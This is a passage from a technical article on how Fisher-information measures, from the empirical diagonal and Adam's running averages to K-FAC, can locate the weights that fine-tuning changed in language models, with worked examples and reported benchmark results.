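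The two versions agree when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a fraction p of many similar prompts carry the first label and the rest carry the second, the average empirical Fisher is also p(1 − p). Kunstner and colleagues argue that this agreement requires a model that can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data relative to its size. High accuracy is not enough, since in one of their examples simple classifiers that could not represent the true distribution scored at least 85 per cent, but their empirical Fisher was far from the true one.

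The true and empirical Fisher can give very similar results in practice. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to the Fisher matrix, to rank 500,000 training sentences by their influence on a small language model's grammar. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.998, and their top 60,000 sentences overlapped by 97 per cent. The sentences came from the model's own training corpus, where its predictions should match the data fairly well on average. Rankings of weights could be less stable than these rankings of sentences.

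An audit often lacks that advantage, because the auditor runs a finished model on texts from elsewhere. *Less is MoE* (2026), a paper on removing parts of language models, uses the empirical Fisher in this way and acknowledges that the bias of the empirical Fisher can be too large to ignore.

### When the gradients vanish

A model that fits its training data almost perfectly gives the correct answers probabilities close to 1, so an empirical Fisher computed on those data is close to zero. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports this problem with EWC. When the Fisher was computed after training had converged, the penalty was only about 0.0001 times the loss on the data, too small to have any effect. The study instead computed the Fisher at the tenth pass through the data, when the gradients were still large. This restored the penalty, but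 the Fisher then measured sensitivity at weights the model no longer had. Kunstner and colleagues show that, for models trained on squared error, the true Fisher does not shrink with the errors, so computing it at the final weights would be a more direct remedy.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, proposed another remedy for image classifiers, which is to reverse the sign of every logit before computing the gradients. In the two-answer example, this replaces (1 − p)² with p², so a confident correct answer gets a value near 1. On benchmarks where the network had to learn new classes, their method raised final accuracy by up to 53 percentage points over plain EWC. Their code builds on PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found the batched version, so they may have compared their method with an especially weak form of EWC.

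The improvement does not mean that p² estimates KL divergence better. When a model is 99 per cent confident, a small change in the logits hardly affects its output, and a low Fisher value correctly reflects that. But training on a new task can move the weights far enough to overturn a confident answer. A measure that does not depend on confidence may then protect the old task better, even though it estimates the effect of a small change less accurately.

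### Sampling from the model

Using sampled answers takes no more compute than using fixed ones, apart from the sampling itself. Kunstner and colleagues note that one answer sampled from the model per input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, and they recommend the true Fisher in almost all cases.

The estimate can still be noisy. At p = 0.99, the unlikely answer turns up once in 100 draws on average, and these draws supply 99 per cent of the true Fisher's value. A researcher who draws one answer for each of 100 such prompts has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the unlikely one, and would then estimate 0.0001 when the true value is 0.0099. This noise may be why sampled labels did slightly worse than the exact version on CIFAR-10. A classifier with ten classes can avoid the noise by including all ten instead of sampling. A language model has far too many possible continuations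 for that, but drawing several per text reduces the noise.

Sampling answers from the model also makes it less important whether the researcher squares the gradients before or after adding them across tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to some weight is 2. Squaring the gradient of the whole answer gives (2 + 2)² = 16, while squaring each token's gradient and then adding gives 2² + 2² = 8. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two methods agree on average when the answers come from the model, because the products between different tokens' gradients average to zero. These products need not cancel when the answers are fixed.

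The same reasoning applies to batches. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, samples one response per prompt, averages the gradients over a batch of B prompts, squares the result and multiplies it by B. On average, this gives the correct diagonal for those prompts. The batched version that van de Ven tested uses fixed labels, so it lacks this guarantee.

The Fisher matrix can depend heavily on which answers count as likely. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average Fisher information per token for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, first with the model's own probabilities and then with every token in the vocabulary equally likely, which nobody would do in an audit. The second figure was 6.4 times the first before reinforcement learning and 23 times the first after 1,000 steps.

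### Reusing Adam's running average

Adam adjusts the step size for each weight using a running average of squared gradients, v. At every training step it computes

v_new = βv_old + (1 − β)ḡ²,

where ḡ is the average gradient over the current batch and β is usually 0.999. When v stands in for a diagonal Fisher, *Fishers for Free?* calls it the "Squisher", short for squared gradient accumulator in place of the Fisher.

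Adam squares a batch's average gradient, ḡ, while the empirical Fisher averages the squared gradients of single examples. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and variance σ² across all the examples in the data, its empirical Fisher is μ² + σ². The average of ḡ² over batches of B independent examples is μ² + σ²/B. Multiplying this by B gives Bμ² + σ², which is close to the empirical Fisher only if Bμ² is small compared with σ².

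That condition holds for a weight whose gradients mostly cancel between examples, as they tend to near the end of training. It can fail for a weight that training is still pushing in one direction. If μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the empirical Fisher is 1.01, but the rescaled Adam value is 1.64 for batches of 64 and 11.24 for batches of 1,024. So with large batches, Adam's average can exaggerate the importance of weights that were still moving steadily. An auditor might find that useful, but it measures the progress of training rather than sensitivity.

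Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. With β = 0.999, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago still counts 37 per cent as much as the latest one, so the average may span an entire short fine-tuning run. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this need not make a ranking of weights by Fisher value unreliable. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, 77 per cent of the weights that began in the top 1 per cent were still there after 250 steps, and 73 per cent after 1,000. Sampling noise in the estimates could explain some of the change.

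Adam's average is computed on the fine-tuning data, with the labels used in training, so an auditor can't recompute it on prompts that bring out a suspected behaviour. The auditor would also need the optimiser's state, which developers rarely share.

*Fishers for Free?* tested the substitute in six settings. The next table gives average accuracy, or a similar average score, in five of them.

| Use of the Fisher diagonal | Computed Fisher | Squisher | Without Fisher |
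|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5 language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging RoBERTa text classifiers | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 |
| Deleting 75% of an image classifier's weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Resetting some of BERT-Large's fine-tuned weights | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| EWC on Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

The sixth setting used the Fisher to predict which dataset would be most useful for preliminary training, and both versions generally did better than ranking the datasets by size. Computing the Fisher took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, while loading Adam's values took less than a second.

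The BERT-Large test comes closest to locating a change. It used Fisher values to choose which fine-tuned weights to keep and reset the rest to their pretrained values. The baseline chose the weights to keep at random. The Squisher and the computed Fisher did almost equally well, and both did much better than the baseline. However, the test ranked weights by F_ii alone, without accounting for how far each had moved.

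Other results were less stable. The Squisher's lead in merging T5 models disappeared when the researchers merged each model's best checkpoint instead of its last. The computed Fisher then scored 59.0 and the Squisher 55.1. In a harder EWC test on shuffled digit images, where the network was not told the task, the Squisher scored 29.6 per cent, below both the computed Fisher (48.3) and training without a penalty (46.7). Scale also mattered on Split CIFAR-100, where using Adam's values without adjusting the penalty strength gave 61.5 per cent, no better than having no penalty.

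All these tests used the empirical Fisher, so the results support replacing it with Adam's average but do not show whether that average agrees with the true Fisher. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar finding for deleting weights from OPT-125M, a small language model. Recomputing the empirical Fisher on 128, 512 or 2,048 samples gave no consistent improvement over Adam's values, even when the method removed 90 per cent of the weights.

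Mahdavinia and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B separately on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and found that the patterns in Adam's averages were very similar across the models. Sensitivity alone may therefore reveal little about what a model learned, and most of the information that distinguishes one fine-tuning run from another would have to come from Δθ.

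They also found that they could compress the averages for each weight matrix into one number per row and one per column with little effect on merging. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this reduces about 16.8 million numbers to 8,192. The useful information may therefore be mainly about which rows and columns are sensitive, which is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from a single weight's score.

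### What the diagonal leaves out

A perfectly estimated diagonal still ignores interactions. In the earlier example with weights A, B and C, the Fisher change scores were 0.005, 0.045 and 0.125 nats, which add up to 0.175. Suppose now that B and C interact, with an off-diagonal Fisher entry F_BC = 4. The diagonal entries and the scores stay the same, but the full quadratic formula gains a term:

F_BC × Δθ_B × Δθ_C = 4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.12.

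If B and C both increased, the total shift is 0.175 + 0.12 = 0.295 nats. If one increased and the other decreased, the 0.12 is subtracted and the total is 0.055 nats. The diagonal alone gives 0.175 nats in both cases.

| Changes in B and C | Total shift from the base model | Shift left after restoring B | Shift left after restoring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | 0.295 | 0.130 | 0.050 |
| Opposite signs | 0.055 | 0.130 | 0.050 |

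When the signs are opposite, the two changes largely cancel. Restoring B to its base value removes the cancellation, so the outputs end up further from the base model's, at 0.130 nats instead of 0.055. Restoring C barely helps, even though C has the highest score. The scores correctly predict how far each restoration would move the fine-tuned model's outputs, but not whether the outputs would move closer to the base model's.

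An auditor can include interactions without computing the whole matrix, by giving weight i the share

½ Δθ_i (FΔθ)_i = ½ E[g_iΔθ_i × (gᵀΔθ)].

The auditor can split the full quadratic total into a share for each weight, using the same gradients as the diagonal. For each sampled answer, the auditor multiplies each gradient entry by the change in its weight, adds up the products to get gᵀΔθ, and multiplies each product by that sum. Averaging the results for each weight over the answers and halving gives its share.

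In the example, B's share is 0.105 and C's is 0.185 when the signs match. When the signs are opposite, B's share is −0.015 and C's is 0.065. B's share is negative because its change offset part of the shift. The formula splits each interaction equally between the two weights by convention, so we still can't tell from these shares which weight caused a behaviour.

The calculation changes if the other weights can adjust. The pruning formula in *Fishers for Free?* replaces F_ii with 1/(F⁻¹)_ii, where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the full matrix. For C, this lowers the sensitivity from 25 to 9 and the estimated effect of restoring C from 0.125 nats to 0.045, because adjusting B can offset part of the loss. K-FAC makes this inverse practical to compute for a language model by approximating the interactions within each layer.

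### Rescaling and rotating the weights

The same network can be parameterized in many ways, and a good measure of where it changed should not depend on which one was chosen. Fisher change scores stay the same when the new parameterization only rescales the weights, because the changes in F_ii and Δθ_i² cancel, as in the earlier example of a doubled weight. A ranking by F_ii alone or by Δθ_i² alone can change.

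A rotation, which mixes several weights together, does alter the scores. Take B and C without any interaction, with Fisher values of 1 and 25 and changes of 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores add up to 0.17 nats, which is also the full quadratic total. Now describe the same two weights by

u = (B + C)/√2 and v = (C − B)/√2.

The Fisher information is 13 for both u and v, and the interaction between them is 12. The changes are 0.283 in u and −0.141 in v, so the scores are 0.52 and 0.13, for a sum of 0.65. The interaction contributes −0.48, which brings the total back to 0.17. The network and its outputs are unchanged, but the sum of the diagonal scores has almost quadrupled.

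In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each attention head computes value vectors and passes them through an output matrix. A programmer can rotate the value vectors and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing the model's outputs. Applying the same rotation to both the base and the fine-tuned model would change the scores of individual weights but not the difference in behaviour between the two models.

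Adding up the scores over a matrix does not remove the problem, as the jump from 0.17 to 0.65 shows. Individual shares that include interactions also change under a rotation, but their sum over any group of weights stays the same if the rotation mixes weights only within that group. An auditor can therefore attribute a shift to a matrix or layer with fewer arbitrary choices than to a single weight.

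## Do the weights with high Fisher scores carry the new behaviour?

Three experiments seem to disagree, but their results are compatible because they ranked weights by different quantities and tested them in different ways. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that the weights with the highest Fisher information before fine-tuning made poor grafts. Mahdavinia and colleagues ranked changes by a Fisher change score and found that the highest-scoring changes preserved a model's new skills better than the largest changes did. Zhang and colleagues trained only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher information and got most of the benefit of training all of them.

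### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, on 13 classification tasks. For each task they looked for a grafting region, a small set of weights whose fine-tuned values restore most of the new skill when copied into the base model. They marked the weights to copy with a mask of zeros and ones, and searched for the mask that gave the grafted model the lowest loss on the task. Gradients can't adjust a mask limited to those two values, so each entry could take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The search started from the weights that had moved furthest during fine-tuning and ran for 100 steps.

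With 4,096 training examples per class, regions containing at most 0.01 per cent of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. Regions of the same size made up of the weights that had changed most worked much less well.

On four tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues compared these regions with the weights that had the highest Fisher information in the base model. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News), deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and deciding whether two questions mean the same (QQP). The table gives each grafted model's accuracy, or F1, a related measure, for QQP. The last column gives the overlap between the learned region and the high-Fisher set, calculated as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either.

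| Task (score with all changes) | Weights grafted | Learned region | Highest Fisher | Random | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (92.3) | 0.01% | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 9.2% |
| | 0.1% | 92.5 | 91.5 | 77.8 | 4.1% |
| | 1% | 92.3 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 1.9% |
| AG News (92.7) | 0.01% | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 7.6% |
| | 0.1% | 90.8 | 82.4 | 66.0 | 1.8% |
| | 1% | 91.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 1.1% |
| QNLI (88.0) | 0.01% | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 8.1% |
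| | 0.1% | 86.0 | 81.3 | 50.7 | 4.8% |
| | 1% | 86.5 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 1.9% |
| QQP (79.6) | 0.01% | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 11.4% |
| | 0.1% | 78.2 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 6.6% |
| | 1% | 78.7 | 75.9 | 51.8 | 2.3% |

With 0.01 per cent of the weights grafted, the high-Fisher grafts averaged 73, about halfway between random weights (61) and the learned regions (86). Panigrahi and colleagues call the overlap between the high-Fisher weights and the learned regions minimal, at under 10 per cent, although one QQP figure is slightly higher. An overlap of 9.2 per cent means that two equally large sets share about 17 per cent of their weights, whereas two random sets of that size would share only 0.01 per cent. Fisher information was therefore far better than chance at predicting which weights the search would pick, though it missed most of them.

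One reason for the misses is that Fisher information in the base model does not measure what fine-tuning changed. A sensitive weight that barely moved, like weight A in the earlier example, adds almost nothing to a graft. The comparison did not include the Fisher change score, so it is evidence against ranking by sensitivity alone. The search also had the advantage of using labelled examples to look for weights that improved task performance.

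Restoring accuracy does not restore everything that fine-tuning changed. Panigrahi and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is in its answers and how often it is right. On SST-2, the fine-tuned model had a calibration error of 7.4 percentage points. The learned region, 0.01 per cent of the weights, matched the model's accuracy but had an error of 3.1 points, while the high-Fisher weights gave slightly lower accuracy and an error of 8.5 points. The high-Fisher weights may have carried over the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which is a real change in its outputs but is not needed to classify reviews correctly.

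*Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar search on twelve language tasks and recovered 99 per cent of the fine-tuned performance with 1 per cent of the weights. The regions for different tasks mostly overlapped by less than 5 per cent. Regions for sentiment tasks overlapped more, and fine-tuning changed their shared weights in almost the same direction. This suggests that learned regions reflect something about the tasks, even if other regions would work too.

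### Keeping the changes with the highest scores

Fast Fisher Grafting, the method of Mahdavinia and colleagues, uses Adam's running average v_i in place of F_ii, so the score for each change is Δθ_i² × v_i. It ranks all the changes in the model together and reverts all but the highest-scoring ones.

They tested it on their Llama models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. On IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, keeping 1 to 5 per cent of the changes, chosen by this score, gave results 0.10 to 0.16 higher (out of 1) than keeping the same number of the largest changes. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model with 20 per cent of its changes scored 0.834, against 0.788 for the complete fine-tuned model. On the MATH benchmark, a model with 40 per cent of its changes scored 32.5 per cent, against 31.6 per cent for the complete model.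 The coding gain is only seven or eight problems, so luck may explain part of it. Still, the models did well on these tests without most of their changes.

Adam's step sizes help to explain why the score and the size of a change give different rankings. At each step, Adam moves weight i by roughly −η m_i/√v_i, where η is the learning rate and m_i is a running average of the weight's gradient. If v_i stays about the same throughout training, then

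Δθ_i ≈ −η (Σ m_i)/√v_i, and therefore Δθ_i² v_i ≈ η² (Σ m_i)².

Adam divides each update by √v_i, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. The score multiplies by v_i, which undoes this, so it ranks weights roughly by the total gradient they received. For example, if one weight has a steady gradient of 0.01 and another has one of 0.0001, Adam moves both about equally far, but the first weight's score is 10,000 times higher.

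The same property of Adam may explain why some models have no small grafting region. Panigrahi and colleagues found their regions in models trained with stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When they trained models on a single task with AdamW, a variant of Adam, no small region worked well unless training also penalised the total movement of the weights. Models trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once did have small regions, so the optimiser is not the whole explanation. Whether a new skill has a small region can still depend on how the developer trained the model.

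The two rankings also point to different parts of the network. Attention layers use query and key matrices to choose which earlier tokens to draw on, and value matrices to determine what information to take from them. In the mathematics model, with 40 per cent of all changes kept, Fast Fisher Grafting reverted about 99 per cent of the changes to the first layer's query and key matrices, while ranking by size reverted only about 70 per cent. In the fifth layer's value matrix, Fast Fisher Grafting reverted 18 per cent of the changes and ranking by size reverted 58 per cent. Both versions of the model kept their fine-tuned performance, so a grafting test at this density can't show which ranking better locates the new behaviour.

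The location also varied with the task and the model. Fast Fisher Grafting kept more query and key changes in the mathematics model than in the instruction-following model, often about twice as many. In layers 23 to 31, it kept more feed-forward changes in the instruction-following model. In RoBERTa, the regions that He and colleagues identified lay mostly in the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing between parts of the network. These differences could come from the model, the optimiser or the way of choosing weights, so a pattern found in one setting is a poor guide to where to look in another.

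Mahdavinia and colleagues did not include a random-mask control in their test of single models. The nearest comparison comes from merging several fine-tuned models into one. DARE, a method that drops changes at random and enlarges the rest, averaged 0.417 across five abilities, compared with 0.551 for plain averaging of the models. Fast Fisher Grafting combined with plain averaging reached 0.560. Dropping changes at random hurt performance in that test, but merging adds conflicts between models that do not arise when grafting a single model.

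### Predicting where reinforcement learning will act

Zhang and colleagues used Fisher information to predict where training could have a large effect before it began. Let h_i be the derivative of log p_θ(y|x) with respect to weight i, so that F_ii is the average of h_i². In reinforcement learning, the expected gradient for that weight is

g_i = E[(r − r̄) h_i],

where r is the reward for a response and r̄ is the average reward for responses to the same prompt. Subtracting r̄ makes no difference to the result, because h_i averages to zero for each prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average of the product:

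|g_i| ≤ √E[(r − r̄)²] × √F_ii.

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the first factor is at most 0.5. A weight with Fisher information of 0.0001 therefore can't have an expected gradient above 0.005, whichever answers earn the reward. High Fisher information allows a large gradient but does not guarantee one. If a weight affects only the layout of answers, and layout doesn't affect the reward, its expected gradient is zero.

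A similar bound holds for fine-tuning on fixed examples, but it is much weaker. If a prompt has one training answer and the model gives it probability p, the first factor becomes √(1/p − 1), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 32 when p is 0.001. A long answer written by someone else can have a far smaller probability, so the bound allows very large gradients even for weights with little Fisher information. The bound is most useful when a model trains on its own responses.

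In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a contrast that fits this account. Across ten pairs of published models, reinforcement learning and related methods left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all the weight matrices rather than concentrated in a few layers.

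Rounding probably accounts for some of the unchanged weights. The models used a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so many smaller changes disappear when a developer saves the model. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. An auditor who finds that Δθ_i is zero in a published model therefore can't conclude that training never changed the weight. The bound also doesn't fully explain which weights change, because it limits gradients, and Adam takes larger steps, relative to the gradient, for weights with small gradients.

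To test their prediction, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with rewards for solving mathematics problems. Before training, the 1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4 per cent of the 1 per cent with the largest gradients, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Sampling noise may have increased this overlap, because gradient estimates are noisier for weights with high Fisher information.

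Training only selected weights is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights with the highest Fisher information in the base model, froze the rest and ran 1,000 training updates. They compared the results with training the same number of randomly chosen weights and with training every weight. Training every weight raised accuracy on a set of 500 problems from 22.7 to 56.4 per cent.

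| Weights trained | Accuracy, highest Fisher | Accuracy, random | Share of full gain, highest Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% | 85.2% |
| 0.5% | 54.0% | 26.4% | 92.9% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% | 98.8% |

A similar gap appeared when a model was trained by distillation, in which a larger model supplies the training signal. Training only the 0.5 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher information gave 89 per cent of the full gain on 30 competition problems, while training randomly chosen sets of the same size gave no gain.

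Fisher information was also highly concentrated in the Qwen model. The averages Zhang and colleagues report imply that the top 0.1 per cent of weights held about 82 per cent of the total on the Fisher matrix's diagonal. Since the model was so sensitive to these weights, it is not surprising that training them was enough to change its behaviour.

### Weights that could learn, weights that training used, and weights it needed

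The tea-and-coffee model shows why these experiments can give different answers. Suppose the gap between the two logits depends on the sum of 100 interchangeable weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight by 0.00405, which raises the probability of "tea" from 0.5 to 0.6.

If a researcher freezes 99 of the weights and trains the remaining one with steps a hundred times as large, that weight moves by 0.405 and the probability still reaches 0.6. So any one of the weights could have learned the behaviour. But ordinary fine-tuning changed all 100, and grafting one of those changes onto the original model raises the probability only to 0.501. Reverting one change lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.599, so no single change is necessary. All 100 weights have the same Fisher information and change score. In this model, it is reasonable to say that the behaviour lies in the group of weights rather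 than in any particular one.

| Question about a set of weights | Test | Relevant Fisher quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Could these weights learn the behaviour? | Train only these weights, starting from the base model | F_ii in the base model |
| Did fine-tuning use them? | Graft their changes into the base model | Fisher change score |
| Does the fine-tuned model need their changes? | Revert their changes | Fisher change score in the fine-tuned model, including interactions |

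Zhang and colleagues asked whether weights with high Fisher scores could learn a new behaviour. Panigrahi and colleagues selected weights by sensitivity, which bears mainly on that question, but tested them by grafting, which means copying their fine-tuned values into the original model. Grafting tests whether the changes to those weights carry the behaviour, so a poor result is less surprising. Fast Fisher Grafting used a score that includes how much each weight changed, and it did better on this kind of test. None of these Fisher scores is specific to one behaviour, so tests are still needed to check whether the selected weights carry the behaviour of interest.

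Some weights can learn a task even though ordinary fine-tuning mostly relies on others. RoBERTa's biases, the constants that its layers add to their outputs, are an example. Training only the biases, a method called BitFit, gave 87.8 per cent accuracy on QNLI, compared with 88.0 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only the biases from an ordinarily fine-tuned model onto the pretrained one, they recovered little of the skill.

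The second and third questions matter most in an audit of a finished model, because weights that could have learned a behaviour may have contributed little to it.

### Why many different masks work

The random masks of Zhang and colleagues did badly, but other researchers have trained random sets of weights successfully. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. They tried 20 random masks, each covering 1 per cent of the weights. Nearly all matched or beat full training, even though any two masks overlapped by only about 0.5 per cent, the amount expected by chance.

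The difference most likely comes from the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate for every mask. Adewuyi and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher for a 1 per cent mask than for full training, and 1,000 times higher for a 0.1 per cent mask. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so training a random 1 per cent of the weights at the usual rate would produce only about 1 per cent of the usual effect. Making the steps 100 times larger compensates for this. High-Fisher weights need a smaller increase because the outputs respond more strongly to small changes in them. The studies also used different models and training lengths, and neither compared the two kinds of mask with each at its best learning rate.

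Adewuyi and colleagues use the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix to explain why random masks work. On the sorting task, they estimated that only about 44 directions mattered in a model with 490 million weights. If each of those directions involves a very large number of weights, a random set of far more than 44 weights can reproduce movement along all of them. Many different sets can then produce nearly the same change in outputs.

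This argument assumes that no weight dominates any of the important directions, which is doubtful if Fisher information is as concentrated as it was in the Qwen3 model. But random masks may work partly because they include some of the most sensitive weights. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the most sensitive 1 per cent are 15 million weights, and a random 1 per cent mask would contain about 150,000 of them.

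Adewuyi and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when they trained around 0.01 per cent of the weights or fewer, and that training collapsed more often with random masks than with full training. Training weights in only the first or last layer did worse than training the same number spread randomly across the model, so the choice of weights still matters, even though many choices work.

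Ordinary training can also use different weights each time. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, the two runs shared about 60 per cent of their changed weights, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. They also retrained the base model, updating only the weights that an earlier full run had changed. They did this with two training methods, and the resulting models did at least as well as the fully trained ones on every test. Between 90 and 94 per cent of the weights ended up at effectively the same values as in the full run, though much of this agreement is automatic because the frozen weights had barely moved in the full run. Training only the weights that one run changed was therefore enough to learn the behaviour, but another run would have changed a partly different set.

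An auditor can check how much a location depends on the method by repeating the selection with other reference inputs or another scoring rule. If the resulting masks share few weights but all pass the grafting test, the individual weights in any one mask are weak evidence of where the behaviour is located. If the masks are concentrated in the same layer or matrix, that broader location is more credible, provided random masks with the same number of weights in each layer don't pass the test as easily.

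### Training the least sensitive weights

A developer can also put a new behaviour in weights with very low Fisher information. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) does this with a method called TaLoS, which computes the Fisher information of each weight in the base model, freezes the 90 to 99 per cent of weights with the highest values and trains the rest. The aim is to let a developer add together the weight changes for separate tasks without the tasks interfering with each other.

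TaLoS relies on the least sensitive weights being largely the same for every task. To test this, Iurada and colleagues used data from one task to find the least sensitive 10 per cent of weights, then set them to zero. The models kept their accuracy on that task and on the others. The researchers then trained the image classifier CLIP ViT-B/32 separately on several tasks and added the weight changes together. The combined model averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy with TaLoS and 71.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. For the language model T5-Large, the figures were 79.1 and 75.4 per cent.

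Subtracting a task's changes from the base model also removed the ability more cleanly with TaLoS than with ordinary fine-tuning. In the same image classifier, accuracy on the target task fell to 11.0 per cent with TaLoS and 24.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on a control task was about 60 per cent in both cases. The reported averages imply that accuracy on single tasks was roughly 88 per cent with TaLoS and 93 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, so training the insensitive weights was enough for the model to learn most of each task, but not quite all of it.

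Weights with little individual effect can have a large effect together. Suppose that 1,000 weights each have Fisher information of 0.0001 and move the outputs in the same direction. If each changes by 0.1, its Fisher change score is ½ × 0.0001 × 0.1² = 0.0000005 nats, and the scores total only 0.0005 nats. With interactions between the weights included, the predicted shift is ½ × (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1)² = 0.5 nats, a thousand times larger.

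Ranking the weights of a TaLoS model by the base model's Fisher information would put all the changed weights at the bottom of the list. The Fisher change score would avoid this mistake, because every frozen weight has Δθ_i = 0 and so scores zero. In such a model, listing the changed weights would narrow the search more than any measure of sensitivity.

Pang and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained the more sensitive layers. They scored each layer by averaging the empirical Fisher over its weights, and found that layers with higher scores tended to change their input more. The correlation between a layer's Fisher score and the similarity of its input and output was between −0.76 and −0.91 across four models and two kinds of task. Measuring this similarity takes less computation than the Fisher score because it requires no gradients, so they used it to choose layers and added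 LoRA adapters only where it was low.

In Llama-3.2-3B, adding adapters only to the selected layers raised average accuracy on mathematics from 55.0 to 66.9 per cent, compared with 65.8 per cent when every layer had adapters. It also preserved more commonsense reasoning. The base model scored 59.1 per cent on commonsense tests, and the score fell to 58.1 per cent with adapters in the selected layers and 43.8 per cent with adapters in every layer.

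TaLoS and the layer-selection method both reportedly caused fewer side effects than training the whole model, although TaLoS favours insensitive weights and the layer-selection method favours sensitive layers. Part of the benefit in both cases may come from training less of the model. Training less was not enough by itself in the CLIP classifier, where LoTA, a sparse method that selects task-specific weights, reached only 64.9 per cent after the changes were combined. A comparison with randomly chosen layers of the same number and size would help show how much of the advantage in the Llama model came from choosing sensitive layers.

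## What do K-FAC directions show that single weights do not?

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) includes interactions between weights in the same matrix, which a diagonal Fisher matrix leaves out. It describes a change in a matrix as a sum of directions, each of which changes many weights. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training. Other researchers have since used it to remove memorised text from a language model and to limit the side effects of fine-tuning.

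### Two small matrices in place of a large one

A weight matrix W turns a vector of input activations, a, into a vector of outputs, Wa. Let d hold the derivatives of log p_θ(y|x) with respect to those outputs. Raising the weight W_ij slightly raises output i by the same amount times a_j, so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to W_ij is d_i a_j. The Fisher entry for two weights, W_ij and W_kl, is therefore

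E[d_i a_j × d_k a_l] = E[(d_i d_k) × (a_j a_l)].

K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

E[(d_i d_k) × (a_j a_l)] ≈ E[d_i d_k] × E[a_j a_l] = G_ik × A_jl.

The gradient matrix G = E[ddᵀ] has one row and column per output, and the activation matrix A = E[aaᵀ] has one row and column per input. In matrix notation, F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A.

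A 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion weights, has about 45 million weights. Its full Fisher block has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. G and A together have 4,096² + 11,008², or about 138 million, only three times as many as the diagonal.

The replacement is exact if activations and derivatives are independent. In general they are not, and *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) shows that K-FAC then adds terms that combine the activations from one text with the derivatives from another. The error can be large for rare behaviours. Suppose an input activation and an output derivative both equal 1 on the same 1 per cent of texts and 0 on the rest. The true Fisher information of the weight between them is 0.01, but K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundred times too small.

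K-FAC as usually applied also ignores interactions between different matrices, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes. Martens and Grosse derived it for matrices that a network uses once per input, whereas a transformer uses each matrix at every token position. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes two versions of K-FAC for such networks, which differ in how they treat token positions.

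### From weights to directions

Let u_i be an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i, and v_j an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j. Each pair gives a matrix u_i v_jᵀ of the same size as W. Adding ε times this matrix to W shifts the model's outputs by about

½ε² (u_iᵀGu_i)(v_jᵀAv_j) = ½ε² λ_i μ_j nats.

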